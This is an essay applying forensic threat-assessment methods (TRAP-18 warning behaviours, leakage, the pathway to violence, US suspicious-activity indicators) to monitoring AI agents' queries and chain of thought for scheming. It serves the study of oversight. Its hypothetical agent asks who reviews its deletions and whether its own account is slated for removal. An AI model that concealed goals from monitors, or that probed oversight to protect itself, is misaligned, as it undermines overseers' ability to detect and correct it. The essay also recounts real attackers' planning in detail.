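# Inferring harmful intent from an AI system's questions with the methods of forensic threat assessment

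## What is threat assessment, and what would it mean to apply it to an AI system's questions?

Threat assessment is the practice of gathering facts about a person or group whose behaviour has caused concern, judging whether they are moving toward planned violence, and acting to prevent it. The United States Secret Service developed the approach to protect presidents and other leaders from assassination, and schools, universities, employers and police forces later adopted it. *A Directory of Threat Assessment Models* (Seaward, Marchment and Gill, 2024) describes 27 versions that teams have put into practice. Teams rely mostly on indirect evidence, because people who plan an attack rarely warn the victim. Many of them do tell someone else, study the target or test its security, and a team tries to notice this in time. The Secret Service's *Behavioral Threat Assessment Units* (2024), a guide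 for state and local police, extends the work to cases where, as VOA reported, officers have serious concerns but nobody has broken a law.

AI systems also ask for information when they search the web, open files, question the people they work for, and write out questions to themselves as they reason. If a system were working toward something its developers would not want, some of those questions might show it, as a would-be attacker's research sometimes does. But threat assessors worked out their methods on people who plan violence, and the conditions under which those methods would work on software need to be stated carefully.

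### Planned and impulsive violence

In *Affective and predatory violence* (2025), the forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy uses ten criteria to distinguish two modes of violence. He describes impulsive, or "affective", violence as a reaction to a perceived threat. Fear or anger comes first, the body is highly aroused, and the only goal is to make the threat go away. It lasts seconds or minutes because the body cannot keep it up for longer. Planned, or "predatory", violence is calm and purposeful. It can serve almost any goal, from money to revenge to religious duty, and the preparation can take days or years. Meloy cites FBI research in which 62% of a sample of active shooters had spent between one month and two years planning. The two modes are ends of a spectrum, so a single act can have features of both.

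Threat assessors deal with targeted violence, violence that someone plans in advance against a chosen person, group or place. The definition has narrowed over time. In *Threat Assessment*, an early statement of the method, Fein, Vossekuil and Holden (1995) defined it by an identifiable attacker and an identifiable target, and allowed that the act might be opportunistic. Borum, Fein and colleagues (1999), in an article also titled *Threat Assessment*, wrote that such acts "are neither impulsive nor spontaneous", and most later writers have kept premeditation in the definition.

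Planning an attack can produce signs that an assessor can look for. Borum and colleagues describe how a person who means to attack has to choose a target, a time, an approach and a means. To make these choices, the person may look for information about the target, the setting or similar earlier attacks, and may talk to friends or keep a diary during the weeks or months this takes. Someone who throws a punch in a bar has made none of these choices, so an assessor would have found nothing the week before. Almond, Zamany and colleagues (2026) write in *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners* that threat assessment is ineffective when a person gives no discernible signal before the act, and so it applies only to planned violence. Even then, somebody has to notice the signs, and a careful planner shows no flushed face or clenched fists on the approach and may have hidden everything else.

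### How threat assessment differs from risk assessment

Violence risk assessment is a related and better-known field. Psychiatrists, psychologists and prison services use it to estimate how likely a patient or prisoner is to be violent in future, usually to inform decisions about release, treatment or supervision. A common tool is the HCR-20, which lists twenty risk factors. Ten concern the person's history, five concern recent and current psychological functioning, and five concern how the person is likely to cope given the plans for their future. *Evaluation of a modified procedure for rating the presence of HCR-20 V3* (Minoudis, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested the current version on 225 men in English prisons and secure hospitals.

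Threat assessment starts because somebody did or said something worrying. According to Seaward and colleagues, the team therefore has less information and less time than in traditional risk assessment, the facts keep changing, and there is usually a particular target to protect. Guldimann and Meloy (2020), in *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism*, explain the difference using the base rate, which is how common the feared outcome is in a population before anyone has looked for signs. Traditional risk assessment places an individual relative to his group's base rate, while threat assessment follows one person in real time.

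Targeted attacks have a very low base rate. Borum and colleagues thought statistical formulas would probably never be useful for predicting a school or workplace homicide, because high accuracy is close to mathematically impossible when almost nobody in the population goes on to attack. But they did not think rarity was enough reason to dismiss a case. If a worker threatens to kill a supervisor, the employer cannot ignore the threat just because hardly any workers kill their supervisors.

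Borum and colleagues rejected profiling for a related reason. Most people who fit a profile of an attacker will never attack anyone, and some attackers will not fit it. A profile that assumed presidential assassins were men would have ruled out Lynette Fromme and Sara Jane Moore, who each tried to kill President Gerald Ford in 1975. Borum and colleagues wanted to know whether a person's recent behaviour suggested movement toward violence against a particular target.

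The gap between the two fields is easy to overstate. The designers of the HCR-20 meant it to pick up changes in risk, and Almond and colleagues point out that both fields aim to evaluate and manage the risk of violence, often with similar tools. The best-supported difference is in their pace. In *School Threat Assessments*, the psychologist Langman (2017) warns school teams that an assessment is never finished in one sitting, because the level of risk can change suddenly.

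### Making a threat and posing one

People make threats for many reasons, and only some of them intend to act or are able to. Fein and colleagues therefore distinguish making a threat from posing one. Some people who make threats also pose one, but many do not, and some people who pose a grave threat never make one.

Secret Service records support this distinction. According to Borum and colleagues, the agency had investigated thousands of threats against the people it protects, and very few of those who made them ever tried to do harm. Of the 43 people who had attacked a public figure in the United States over the previous fifty years, none had first sent a threat directly to the target. These figures concern public figures, and the proportions may differ for violence between former spouses or among school pupils. But they show that a team that waits for an explicit threat will miss some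 people who go on to attack.

Fein and colleagues open with a case of this sort. In April 1993, a few weeks after an anti-abortion activist shot and killed a doctor in Florida, a young man at a protest in Massachusetts told its leader that the killer was a hero. She alerted a police officer the same day. In December 1994 the man, John Salvi, opened fire at two clinics, killing two people and wounding five. He had not threatened anyone in the conversation she reported. Fein and colleagues chose the case knowing how it ended, and it doesn't show how many other people called the killer a hero that spring and committed no violence.

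### Structured professional judgment

An assessor can judge risk from the facts of a case by simply forming an opinion. The actuarial method is the opposite extreme. The assessor scores a list of factors and a formula turns the score into a level of risk, with no room for discretion. Structured professional judgment lies between the two. A trained assessor collects background from several sources, rates a fixed list of factors that research has linked to violence, works out how they fit together in the person's life, and then judges the case as a whole without adding up a score.

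The TRAP-18, a tool Meloy developed for assessing possible terrorists, has eighteen indicators, which the assessor marks as present or absent. Ten are long-standing characteristics, such as a personal grievance. The other eight are warning behaviours, patterns of current conduct that may mean the risk is rising. Suppose police hear of a man who blames a government agency for ruining his business, has adopted an ideology that justifies violence, and spends his evenings on extremist forums. These are all long-standing characteristics, so the assessor would recommend monitoring him. Then his sister reports that he has told her he is going to attack the agency's office. Telling a third party of an intent to harm, which assessors call leakage, is one of the eight warning behaviours, and a single warning behaviour is enough to move the case from monitoring to active management. Guldimann and Meloy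 present that rule as a hypothesis, and nobody has derived a cut-off from data.

The structure does seem to help. Amman, Kupper and Meloy (2026), in *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, cite a meta-analysis of 31 studies and 45,673 risk judgments in which structured tools outperformed unaided judgment. Structured judgment predicts about as well as formulas do, according to *“Don’t know” scores should be considered when assessing violence risk for youth*. It gives assessors discretion to consider individual circumstances, but that discretion also allows bias. These comparisons come from violence risk assessment in general, where violence is common enough to count, so they are only weak evidence about rare planned attacks.

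### AI systems that ask questions

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a browser, a file system and the ability to run code. Many agents run on models that write out step-by-step reasoning, their chain of thought, before they answer or act. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers should check this reasoning for signs of an intent to misbehave. A monitor, which may be a person or a program, reads the reasoning and can also watch what the system asks for and does. When the monitor flags something, the developer can block the response, substitute a safer action or investigate further. People disagree about how far the written reasoning can be trusted, and Korbak and colleagues themselves call it an incomplete record.

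Much of this monitoring is motivated by concern about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. A scheming system would have reason not to reveal its goals, so it would resemble a person who poses a threat without making one. A model can also make a threat without posing one, such as when a user asks it to write a villain's speech.

"Query" here will mean any request for information by an AI system. Queries turn up in four places, and an agent with the dull job of tidying up a company's old computer accounts could produce all of them in an afternoon:

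- It asks a person. The agent writes to its supervisor to find out whether anyone will review the deletions.
- It searches the web, perhaps for how the company's logging software records a deleted account.
- It looks something up through a tool, for instance by opening the file that lists who has administrator rights.
- It poses a question in its own reasoning, such as whether its own account is on the list for deletion.

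These kinds of question differ in who is likely to notice them. A supervisor who gets an odd question can ask about it. A search leaves a record if someone has arranged to keep one. Ordinary work involves hundreds of file lookups, so one more hardly stands out. A question in the system's reasoning is addressed to no one. Its closest human counterpart is probably a diary entry, which Borum and colleagues list among the places where an attacker's plans may appear.

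A monitor watching that agent mid-task is in the position of a threat assessor, who must judge a single live case from partial information while the facts keep changing. A developer deciding whether to release a model is closer to a risk assessor, who estimates a general tendency across many situations.

### Why a question is weak evidence

Each of the tidying agent's queries has an innocent explanation. An agent that wants its work checked needs to know who reviews it, and so does an agent that wants to avoid the check. An agent needs the list of administrators to remove old accounts safely, but it would also need the list to take over an account. Harmless and harmful plans require much of the same information, and if harmless and harmful agents ask a question equally often, an observer can't use it to tell them apart.

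The same is true of people. Robert Bowers, who murdered eleven worshippers at a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018, did much of his research on public web pages. A newcomer hoping to attend a service could have opened some of the same pages. Amman and colleagues found 72% of the TRAP-18's indicators in his case, but their evidence included what investigators learned only after the attack. Nobody was assessing him beforehand, and his page views alone would not have given anyone a reason to start.

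Threat assessors interpret what a person has looked up in light of the rest of his file. Borum and colleagues give investigators ten questions to work through. One covers an interest in weapons, murder or earlier attackers, including inquiries about how to get a weapon or what the consequences of an attack would be. The others cover such things as motive, what the person has told other people, his ability to carry out a plan, recent losses, and whether his account of events matches what he has done. Anyone assessing an AI system's queries will also need a file of some kind, but it is not obvious what belongs in it when the subject has no career to lose and no relatives to interview.

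### Three separate claims

Any argument from human warning signs to AI systems involves three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the signs are valid for people, meaning that people who go on to attack show them more often than comparable people who do not. The second is that observers can find the signs in AI systems, so that two careful readers of a log would agree that an agent had, for example, tested a safeguard. The third is that the signs mean the same thing in AI systems as in people, so an agent that shows them is more likely to be working toward harm.

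In people, warning behaviours are an imperfect sign of violence to come. Almond and colleagues studied 257 adults who had made an explicit threat of violence, and found that those who never acted on it had also shown a fair number of warning behaviours. These signs may be easier to find in an AI system than in a person, because a developer can record every search an agent makes, while police often learn what someone was reading only after seizing the computer.

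An observer who reads in a log that an agent asked who is watching can conclude only that the agent asked. Treating the question as a warning sign assumes that it means the same thing coming from an AI agent as from a person, and part of its meaning comes from facts about human life. A person who spends three months researching one building has given up other things to do it, while an agent might do the same research in a few minutes and give up almost nothing. The agent may also have asked because its instructions called for it, or because its training data include many people asking such questions at that point in a job. To find out whether the questions mean the same thing, researchers would need to compare what AI systems ask when their aims, some harmful and some not, have been established by other means.

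## How do threat assessors read leakage, pathway behaviour and other warning signs?

Threat assessors learned much of what they look for from one Secret Service study. Between 1992 and 1997 the psychologist Robert Fein and the agent Bryan Vossekuil studied all 83 people known to have attacked a prominent person in the United States since 1949, or to have come close to doing so. These people were responsible for 74 attacks and near-attacks on presidents, judges, business executives and celebrities. Sixteen belonged to groups, and the other 67 acted alone. Fein and Vossekuil describe the study's design in *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (1998), a guide for police.

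Fein and Vossekuil wanted to know how each person had come to think of assassination, chosen a target and planned the attack, and what, if anything, the person had told others beforehand. They put such questions to attackers in prison and, according to KUNC's *Fame Through Assassination* (2011), combined the answers with other sources. This was sensible because a prisoner may misremember or embellish.

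*Assassination in the United States* (1999) concluded that every attack or near-attack came at the end of a process of thinking and action that made sense in retrospect and that other people could often have noticed. The attackers had little else in common, though nearly all had a history of grievances. They were between 16 and 73 years old, almost half had attended college, and few had been arrested for violent crime. According to the U.S. Secret Service, they also tended to consider several targets before acting, so an assessor can't assume that a person who switches targets has become less dangerous.

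In this study, none of the 43 attackers had first threatened the target directly. *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment* (Meloy and O'Toole, 2011) gives two more figures from it. Among all 83 people studied, including the 40 who got close without attacking, 7%, or about six people, had made a direct threat. But 63% of the 83 had made some kind of threat about the target, usually to relatives, friends or co-workers. The study can't show how often such threats are harmless, because everyone in it had attacked someone or nearly done so.

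### The steps toward an attack

In 2003 the threat management specialists Calhoun and Weston divided the path to intended violence into six steps, each of which leaves different traces. In *The Application of the Path to Intended Violence Model and the TRAP-18*, Allely, Wicks and McLaren explain the steps and apply them to the man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019.

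1. **Grievance.** The person feels wronged or endangered, or wants recognition or revenge. The wrong may be real or imagined. Complaints and quarrels that keep returning to the same subject are typical traces. Andrew Kehoe, who bombed a school in Michigan in 1927, had campaigned against the tax that paid for the building.
2. **Violent ideation.** The person comes to believe that only violence will deal with the grievance. He may discuss this with others or start to admire earlier attackers, as the Christchurch attacker admired the man who carried out the 2011 attacks in Norway.
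3. **Research and planning.** The person gathers information about a target, which can leave searches, notes and lists behind. Investigators later found a budget in which the Christchurch attacker's money ran out in the month he first meant to attack.
4. **Preparation.** The person gets hold of what the attack requires and may put his affairs in order. Purchases and practice leave records. Goodbyes leave only memories: on the night before the attack the man told his mother and sister that he loved them, and both found this out of character.
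5. **Probing and breaching.** The person finds out what security protects the target and how to get past it. Visits to the site with no other purpose are one trace. Trainers sometimes shorten the name to "breach", as Sundermier (2016), in *Warning Behaviors*, does.
6. **Attack.**

People can skip steps or go back to earlier ones. George Sodini, who killed three women at a Pittsburgh gym in August 2009, had set out to do it that January but lost his nerve at the last minute. An assessor who met him in February would have found a man who had retreated from the final step but was still dangerous.

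Allely and colleagues suggest using the steps of the pathway to decide how fast to respond. Someone who is testing security calls for quicker and firmer action than someone who has a grievance but has never spoken of violence. This seems a reasonable rule of thumb, but the model describes people who reached the last step and doesn't estimate how likely someone is to move from one step to the next. Grievances are common, and hardly anyone who has one goes on to plan a murder.

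### The eight warning behaviours

Meloy, Hoffmann and colleagues proposed a broader list of eight signs in *The role of warning behaviors in threat assessment* (2012). Pathway behaviour, the first of the eight, covers the later steps of Calhoun and Weston's model, from research onward, so a grievance alone doesn't qualify.

Most of the examples in the table come from Meloy and O'Toole and from *The 2019 Christchurch terror attack* (Ilardi, Smith and colleagues, 2024). The example for novel aggression is invented.

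| Warning behaviour | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Research, planning or preparation for an attack, or carrying it out | Matti Saari posted videos of himself at a shooting range before he killed ten people at his school in Finland in 2008. |
| Fixation | A growing, unhealthy preoccupation with a person or cause | The Christchurch attacker left a café with his visiting mother because he refused to spend money in "migrant cafes". |
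| Identification | A wish to be a warrior, or a view of oneself as the heir of earlier attackers or the agent of a cause | Kimveer Gill, who attacked a Quebec college in 2006, had posted photographs of himself brandishing weapons and called himself "Angel of Death". |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, separate from the planned attack, that tests whether the person is capable of it | A man who has never hit anyone beats up a stranger. |
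| Energy burst | More frequent or more varied activity related to the target | The Christchurch attacker prepared steadily for sixteen months, then scouted his targets and wrote his manifesto within a few weeks. |
| Leakage | Telling a third party of an intent to harm a target | Maurice Clemmons told people to watch television the next day because he was going to shoot some police officers. He killed four. |
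| Last resort | Desperation, or a conviction that only violence is left and time is short | The Christchurch attacker sold most of his possessions and arranged for his lease to end soon after the date he had set. |
| Directly communicated threat | A threat to the target or to the police | A teenager told his intended victims, "Tomorrow you find out if you live or die." |

Some warning signs are easier to establish than others. Leakage, direct threats and most pathway behaviour are events that a witness or a record can confirm. Fixation, identification and last resort are states of mind, which the assessor has to infer from what the person says and does. Meloy and his co-workers distinguish fixation, which is what a person thinks about all the time, from identification, which is what the person becomes. The two may be hard to tell apart in a live case.

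An energy burst is an increase in the number or variety of a person's activities, each of which may be fairly innocuous, according to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' summary of the definition. No single act can show it, so the assessor has to know how active the person was before. According to the same summary, a loss in love or work often triggers last resort behaviour, so a team has reason to ask about recent events even when the person has said nothing alarming.

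One act can also count as two signs. Before the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado, the two attackers filmed themselves and some friends practising with guns, and Meloy and O'Toole treat the film as both pathway behaviour and identification. Almond and colleagues found that six of the eight signs often appeared together among people who said they had made a violent threat, and clustered more tightly among those who had gone on to be violent. A team that has found three signs may therefore have good reason to worry, but not three independent pieces of evidence.

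### Leakage

O'Toole, who worked for the FBI, introduced the term "leakage" in a 2000 study of school shootings. She defined it broadly as any clue to a student's feelings, fantasies or intentions that might signal violence, such as a boast, poem, doodle or tattoo. Every school shooter in her sample had leaked by this standard, but so have many teenagers who write dark poetry and hurt nobody. In 2011, she and Meloy narrowed the term to its present definition, which requires an intent to harm a target. A violent essay written without that intent no longer counts as leakage, though an assessor may still read it as a sign of fixation or identification.

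People have leaked in conversation, letters, blogs, emails and videos, and the form hardly matters. Sirhan Sirhan, who murdered Senator Robert Kennedy in 1968, told a garbage collector weeks beforehand that he would do it. For months he had also written "RFK must die" over and over in his diary. Meloy and O'Toole count this as leakage too, although it fits awkwardly because a third party learns nothing from a diary that only its writer reads. They include anything an assessor could have discovered before the act, whether or not the writer clearly meant anyone to find it.

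Meloy and O'Toole think people who plan attacks have mixed motives for telling others. Some enjoy the excitement or the feeling of power, or want to frighten the listener. Others are too anxious about what they are about to do to keep it in, and may regret the remark immediately. Sodini blogged about his plan for months, apparently because he wanted attention and expected people to read the blog after his death. Meloy and O'Toole reject the common idea that people leak because they want to be stopped. Attackers would have to expect remorse to want that, and in Meloy and O'Toole's experience they rarely have the conscience for it. This view rests on casework, and it is hard to see how anyone could test it on attackers who died.

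Leakage also varies in how specific it is about the time, place, victim and kind of act. "I'm going hunting" reveals almost nothing, while one mass murderer left a suicide note that described the massacre in detail. Sodini's blog gave his intent and timing but not the exact location. Meloy and O'Toole think more specific leakage is probably a better predictor, but they had no data to confirm it. Even specific leakage doesn't guarantee a response. Five months before Charles Whitman shot people from the University of Texas tower in 1966, he told a university psychiatrist that he had fantasised about doing so. The psychiatrist took no action, and later explained that other students often made similar references to violence.

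Leakage seems to be common among attackers. Researchers found it in 67% of 30 adult mass murderers, and 58% of 34 adolescent mass murderers had made threatening statements about the killing beforehand, usually to third parties. In 81% of 37 school attacks, at least one person knew the attacker was considering or planning it. Meloy and O'Toole treat these figures as rough estimates because the studies defined leakage differently and had no comparison groups. Some attackers leak nothing. Nobody has found evidence that Kehoe told anyone of his plan, though he killed 45 people after months of work inside the school. People at the school noticed his odd behaviour but explained it away.

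People who hear such remarks often fail to report them. Saari's half-sister thought he was joking when he said that maybe he should go to his school and start shooting. The garbage collector who heard Sirhan's remark did nothing. Untrained listeners tend to play down what they hear, partly to manage their own anxiety. The more people know about a plan, the easier it is for each of them to assume that someone else will report it.

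Meloy and O'Toole rightly treat a threat made to the target as a separate sign from leakage. An attacker who wants to succeed has little reason to put the target on guard. In the study of adult mass murderers, two thirds of the whole group had leaked, but only 20% of those who were not psychotic had threatened their targets directly, and none of the psychotic ones had. A study of 24 attacks on European politicians found no known direct threats, although obvious and often flamboyant warning behaviour preceded 46% of the attacks.

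A direct threat predicts violence better when the target is close to the person making it, so a threat to a former wife deserves more weight than the same words in a letter to a senator. Age also matters. Most of the adolescent mass murderers had threatened their targets. According to the *TRAP 18 and Young People Final Report* (2026), young people may have a greater need than adults for others to recognise their message, and so may be "noisier", with more leakage and more direct threats. If assessors grouped leakage and direct threats together, they would lose these distinctions and might find the absence of a direct threat to a public figure reassuring.

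### Coding a case with the TRAP-18

Meloy calls the TRAP-18's eight warning behaviours "proximal", because they tend to appear close to the attack, and its ten long-standing characteristics "distal".

Several of the distal characteristics concern beliefs and emotions. The assessor looks for a personal grievance combined with outrage on behalf of some group, an ideology that justifies violence, and a change in thinking and emotion, in which argument gives way to preaching, anger turns to contempt and disgust, and the person loses his sense of humour. Others concern his relationships and work: rejection by an extremist or other group he wanted to join, dependence on an online community, a thwarted career, and a failure to form any lasting sexual relationship. The remaining three are mental disorder, a history of criminal violence, and creativity in planning something that attackers have not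 done before.

Assessors can mark an item as unknown if they have too little evidence to mark it as present or absent. When a case shows only distal characteristics, the team monitors it by reviewing it regularly and watching what the person does online and offline. A warning behaviour moves the case to active management, in which the team may interview the person and his family, check employment and police records, and draw up a plan to protect the target. Ilardi and colleagues quote Meloy, who compares distal characteristics to storm clouds on the horizon that may or may not come closer, and a warning behaviour to a storm that has reached the backyard.

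Meloy now makes an exception for cases where a team finds grievance, ideology and changed thinking together. These three turned out to cluster with the warning behaviours, so he thinks the team should probably manage such a case actively even if it knows of no warning behaviour. Because the signs come and go, Allely and colleagues recommend repeating the coding during a period of concern to check whether new ones have appeared.

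### The Christchurch attacker

Allely and colleagues coded the Christchurch attacker at two points, about a year before the attack and in the final week. Two of them coded him independently and agreed on every item. In the final week they found five of the eight warning behaviours: pathway, fixation, identification, energy burst and last resort. They also found seven of the ten distal characteristics. The three they did not find were rejection by a group, a thwarted career, and creativity and innovation.

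Agreement between coders doesn't show that they are right. Allely and colleagues leave out creativity, which seems inconsistent with their description of the attacker's livestream as a unique element of the attack. They include criminal violence, although their account of his life mentions no earlier violent crime.

Ilardi and colleagues coded the whole period from January 2017, when he had formed his intent, and found the same five warning behaviours. Some of their evidence is mundane. Their evidence of identification includes military gear he had no practical use for and a manifesto in which he called himself a soldier. Their evidence of fixation includes a line of propaganda that he saved by emailing it to himself during a trip to Poland, which suggests that the cause was on his mind even when he was far from his targets.

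The three signs missing from both lists are novel aggression, leakage and a direct threat. Ilardi and colleagues found no first act of violence that tested the attacker's resolve, though they wonder whether violent video games and frequent practice at a rifle club served a similar purpose. They also found no threat to the mosques or the police.

Researchers disagree about whether the attacker showed leakage. In the last two days he uploaded his manifesto and prepared messages that announced the attack. Allely and colleagues describe some of this as leakage in their account of his preparations, yet they don't include leakage among the five signs they list for that week. Ilardi and colleagues argue that it doesn't count as leakage, because nobody else could open the files until minutes before the first shot and he released them as planned publicity. On their reading, he was broadcasting his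 intent, and by then a warning could hardly have helped anyone.

But he may have leaked earlier. According to the University of Auckland's *Christchurch terror attack* (2026), the terrorism researchers Chris Wilson and Michal Dziwulski have used grammar, word choice and other writing habits to attribute 400 posts on the anonymous forum 4chan to him, all from the five years before the attack. In two of them, written in New Zealand, the writer said he was going to attack mosques in the South Island. If the attribution is correct, he leaked his plan in very specific terms. Ilardi and colleagues, who wrote before the book came out and knew only some of the findings, thought that nobody could be certain who wrote the posts without seeing the originals and more detail on the method.

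Wilson believes that the warning signs were visible to anyone able to look. New Zealand's official inquiry had concluded that the authorities could have detected the attacker only by chance. Even if Wilson and Dziwulski are right about the posts, they knew whose writing to look for, and nobody did before the attack. The case does show that when a published study codes a warning sign as "absent", investigators may just not have found the evidence yet.

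### Conflicting signs, mitigating facts and missing information

Threat assessment teams have no formula for combining these warning signs. Meloy and O'Toole call for a judgment on "the totality of the circumstances" and warn that an assessor who considers one leaked remark by itself will probably get the case wrong. The first job after hearing of such a remark is to look for others and for signs of planning. Different people tend to know about different signs. For example, a brother may have seen a gun at home and a classmate may have heard the threat, without either knowing what the other knows.

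Signs can also move in opposite directions. From the middle of 2018 the Christchurch attacker toned down his political statements, left a far-right Facebook group and stopped donating to far-right causes, while his preparations advanced. Ilardi and colleagues think he went quiet because he felt more exposed. An assessor following his opinions would have thought he was losing interest, so a drop in one sign is reassuring only if the team can see that the others have dropped too. Irony also makes signs hard to read. People in far-right forums joke about violence constantly, and the inquiry into the attack had trouble telling which of the attacker's remarks were serious.

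Mitigating facts deserve the same scrutiny. The TRAP-18 has no items for circumstances that make violence less likely, such as a steady relationship or a job the person cares about, so the team has to use its own judgment about them and can easily give them too much weight. Finnish police interviewed Saari about his videos the day before he attacked his school. His gun was licensed and he had broken no law, and they let him keep it. Those facts were relevant to what the police could do, but they were weak evidence about his intentions. Saari's half-sister and a friend had each heard him talk about a school shooting.

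One of the opening cases in Fein and Vossekuil's guide shows how much a team may have to find out. A man told police that a tenant in his building seemed fixated on a film actor. He had seen posters covering her walls when he went in to fix a toilet. Another tenant then told him the woman had said she and the actor would both be dead in a week, and he read in the newspaper that the actor was coming to the city.

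Plenty of harmless fans own posters, and the remark is second-hand. But the remark is specific about time and victim, and the actor's visit could give her a chance to act on it. A team would need to find out exactly what the other tenant remembers, and whether the woman had tried to get into the event or had a weapon. It would also have to talk to her. If she turned out to be thinking mainly of suicide, the team would have to get her help while still treating an attack on the actor as possible, because many of the attackers in Fein and Vossekuil's study had attempted or considered suicide before they attacked.

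## When does asking questions count as a warning sign?

If the woman with the posters had phoned the venue to ask which door the actor would use, the team would have had to decide what the call meant, since autograph hunters ask the same thing. Research and probing are steps on Calhoun and Weston's pathway to violence, but the team can't use the model to tell which callers are on that path. The US government has written rules for sorting such questions, and researchers have partly tested them.

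### The US standard for suspicious questions

The Nationwide Suspicious Activity Reporting Initiative, which began in 2007, collects reports of behaviour that might precede terrorism. A guard, a bus driver or a police officer notices something, and a local agency writes it up. An analyst at the FBI or at a fusion centre, a state or city hub for sharing information about threats, then compares the report with sixteen categories of behaviour. If the report fits a category, the analyst judges from the context whether there is a possible link to terrorism. The report goes into a national database only if the analyst finds one.

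The Nationwide SAR Initiative's *Suspicious Activity Reporting Indicators and Examples*, an official guide, includes two categories that concern questions and probes. It defines "eliciting information" as seeking information "at a level beyond mere curiosity" about an event, or about details such as a building's purpose, operations or security procedures. "Testing or probing of security" means deliberately interacting with or challenging places, staff or systems in ways that reveal their physical, personnel or cybersecurity capabilities.

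Both definitions also require that the way someone asks or probes would lead a reasonable person to suspect terrorism or another crime. This makes them partly circular, because a question counts as suspicious if a reasonable person would find it suspicious. A guard therefore has to rely largely on the guide's examples to judge which questions are suspicious.

The guide divides the sixteen categories into two groups. Seven, including break-ins, theft and threats, are defined criminal activity. The other nine, including questioning and probing, may or may not be criminal, and the analyst needs more facts about them. This is partly because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, which includes asking questions. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, revised the standard so that agencies should not report protected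 activities without "articulable facts and circumstances" that support a suspicion of terrorism-related crime (ODNI, 2009). The American Civil Liberties Union's *More About Suspicious Activity Reporting* mentions photography and eliciting information as behaviours that this rule covers.

There is also a practical reason, which is that students, tourists and engineers all ask how a dam works, and some ask how its owners protect it. Probing fits the second group less well because some probes are offences in themselves, but a person who tries a locked door may be lost.

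### Features that make a question suspicious

Five features can turn a question into a possible sign of planning. They have different kinds of support, as the table shows. All the examples come from the official guide.

| Feature | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More detail than the asker's role requires | Official criteria, which contrast suspicious interest with the ordinary interest of tourists and engineers | A man who was not a passenger asked a tour bus driver how much fuel the bus held, and where and how often it refuelled. |
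| A focus on safeguards | Official criteria, which name security procedures. Interest in response times is an extension from practice | A person set off a hotel's fire alarm by discharging an extinguisher on the stairs, then appeared in the lobby before leaving. |
| Persistence or rewording after a refusal | Practice. No official definition mentions it, though one example shows it | A man on a watch list kept applying for a permit to drive hazardous materials, although his immigration status ruled him out. |
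| Concealment of purpose | Official criteria, which treat a false identity as a criminal category, and research on terrorism cases | A man asked how much security a shopping centre had. When guards challenged him, he switched to asking about hiring a wheelchair. |
| A link to preparation | Research, and the practice of threat assessors | A man who already had 3,000 pounds of fertiliser asked to borrow a car to buy more, and said he would "make something go boom". |

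The guide doesn't report how these cases ended, so the man who asked about the bus may have been planning an attack or thinking of buying a bus. The examples show what officials want people to report, but nobody has used them to measure how often such reports are right.

Some of the features also occur together for innocent reasons. A journalist investigating security at a port will want detail, concentrate on safeguards and keep asking after a refusal, because the job requires it. Concealment is harder to explain innocently, since a journalist can usually give a name and an employer. In another of the guide's cases, a man at a shipping port refused to identify himself, said he represented the governor's office, asked about foreign military personnel, and ran when staff contacted security. But a thief also needs to know about guards and has the same reason to lie.

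The link to preparation is probably the most informative of the five, because it connects the question to something outside the conversation. Questions about a bus's fuel tank would be much more concerning if the man asking them had explosives in his garage. Threat assessors likewise read a person's research alongside the rest of his file.

### How often attackers ask

START's *Validation of the Nationwide Suspicious Activity Reporting (SAR) Initiative* (2014), from a terrorism research consortium led by the University of Maryland, compares the sixteen categories with what people did beforehand in 351 terrorism cases. The larger of its two datasets, covering 303 cases, contains 2,541 acts of preparation, of which 2,032 fitted one of the categories. Seven categories accounted for 2,011 of those. Questioning and testing security were not among the seven, so together they account for at most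 21 acts, or less than 1% of the 2,541. Misrepresentation, the category closest to concealment, accounted for 334.

In *The Mobilization Puzzle*, Jensen, Doody and colleagues (2023) also found that questions were rare in 1,433 extremist plots and crimes in the United States between 1990 and 2021. Someone tried to elicit information in 4.3% of the cases and tested security in 1.1%. Surveillance of the target was much more common, at 31.5%, and 47.8% involved a threat, often made to friends, relatives or bystanders. Misrepresentation appeared in only 2.8%, far less than the START data would suggest, so the figures depend heavily on which cases and sources researchers use.

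Jensen and colleagues think probing is rare partly because attackers now tend to choose places open to the public. Someone who plans to walk into a supermarket with a gun has little reason to ask about its guards. Questioning still helped distinguish plots to kill or injure at least four people from smaller violent plots, as did collecting weapons, acquiring materials and planning online. This fits the idea that a question matters more when it comes with other preparation.

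The low figures may also mean that people failed to notice the questions. In START's smaller dataset of 48 cases, people noticed almost 90% of the observable criminal signs but only 45% of the observable non-criminal ones, which include questions. Researchers who rely on public sources will probably also find records of stored explosives more easily than records of a conversation with a bus driver.

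These figures don't show how worried anyone should be by a suspicious question. Gruenewald, Parkin and colleagues (2015), who carried out the START study, acknowledge that it can't show whether the categories predict terrorism, because both datasets contain only extremist crimes and terrorism-related indictments. Unlike most research on terrorism, the study by Jensen and colleagues included a comparison group of people who made vague threats but never took steps to carry them out. But these people were extremists too. A bus company has to distinguish attackers from people with harmless interests, such as a retired mechanic who likes engines, and neither study included such people.

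### What attackers search for

A person planning an attack can now look up much of what he might once have had to ask a stranger. In *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers*, Gill, Corner and colleagues (2017) studied 223 people active since 1990 who had either been convicted of a terrorism-related offence in the United Kingdom or died carrying out an attack there. They found that 54% had used the internet to learn about some aspect of what they intended to do, and that the figure rose to 76% from 2012 onward.

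Thirty-two percent had used online material to prepare for an attack, such as bomb-making videos, advice on surveillance and plans of the London Underground. One in ten had gone online to get past an obstacle in their planning, and 9% had chosen a target after online research. In one case the plotters spent up to a month researching the English Defence League, a far-right group, including its activists and the whereabouts of its leader. Half of the convictions were for support such as fundraising or spreading propaganda, so the share who prepared online was probably higher among those who planned an attack.

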